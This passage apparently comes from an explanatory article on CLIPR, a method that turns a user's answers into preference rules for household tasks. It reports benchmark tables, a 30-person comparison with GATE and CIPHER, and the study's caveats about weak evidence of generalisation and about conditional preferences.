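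| Task | No user information | Best other method | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague kitchen requests | 50.3% | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| Putting objects away | 28.0% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

On kitchen requests, CLIPR only matched a prompt containing raw examples with the correct answers. It led by the most on fetching objects, where the user had a fixed order of preference among products such as soft drinks. CLIPR's results also varied widely between models, with standard deviations of 7 to 15 points around the averages.

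Hyk and Saisubramanian then tested CLIPR with 30 people aged 18 to 30. They compared it with CIPHER, which learns from corrections, and GATE, which asks questions but keeps the conversation instead of turning it into rules. The new situations could involve different people, unfamiliar food or a setting outside the kitchen, but they depended on the same kinds of preference.

| Situations | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
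|---|---|---|---|
| 14 similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| 41 new | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's lead over GATE fell from 14.5 points to 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. All three methods did better on the new situations, which the researchers had expected to be harder. The answers may have been easier to guess. In a separate test with an artificial user, models with no information about the user chose correctly in 78.7% of the new situations, compared with 55.4% of the familiar ones. The high scores in new situations are therefore weak evidence that the rules carried over.

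Comparisons of technical answers can't show whether this user also wants short stories, but the system could still find out by asking one question. If it instead waited for the user to reject a short story and then proposed the rule "prefers long answers", CLIPR's check could reject that rule for failing on recent technical questions. The rule "short technical answers, long stories" would pass. CLIPR can already write simple conditions into its rules, such as avoiding caffeine after lunch, but Hyk and Saisubramanian leave more complex conditional preferences to future work. They also assume that preferences stay the same while the system is in use.
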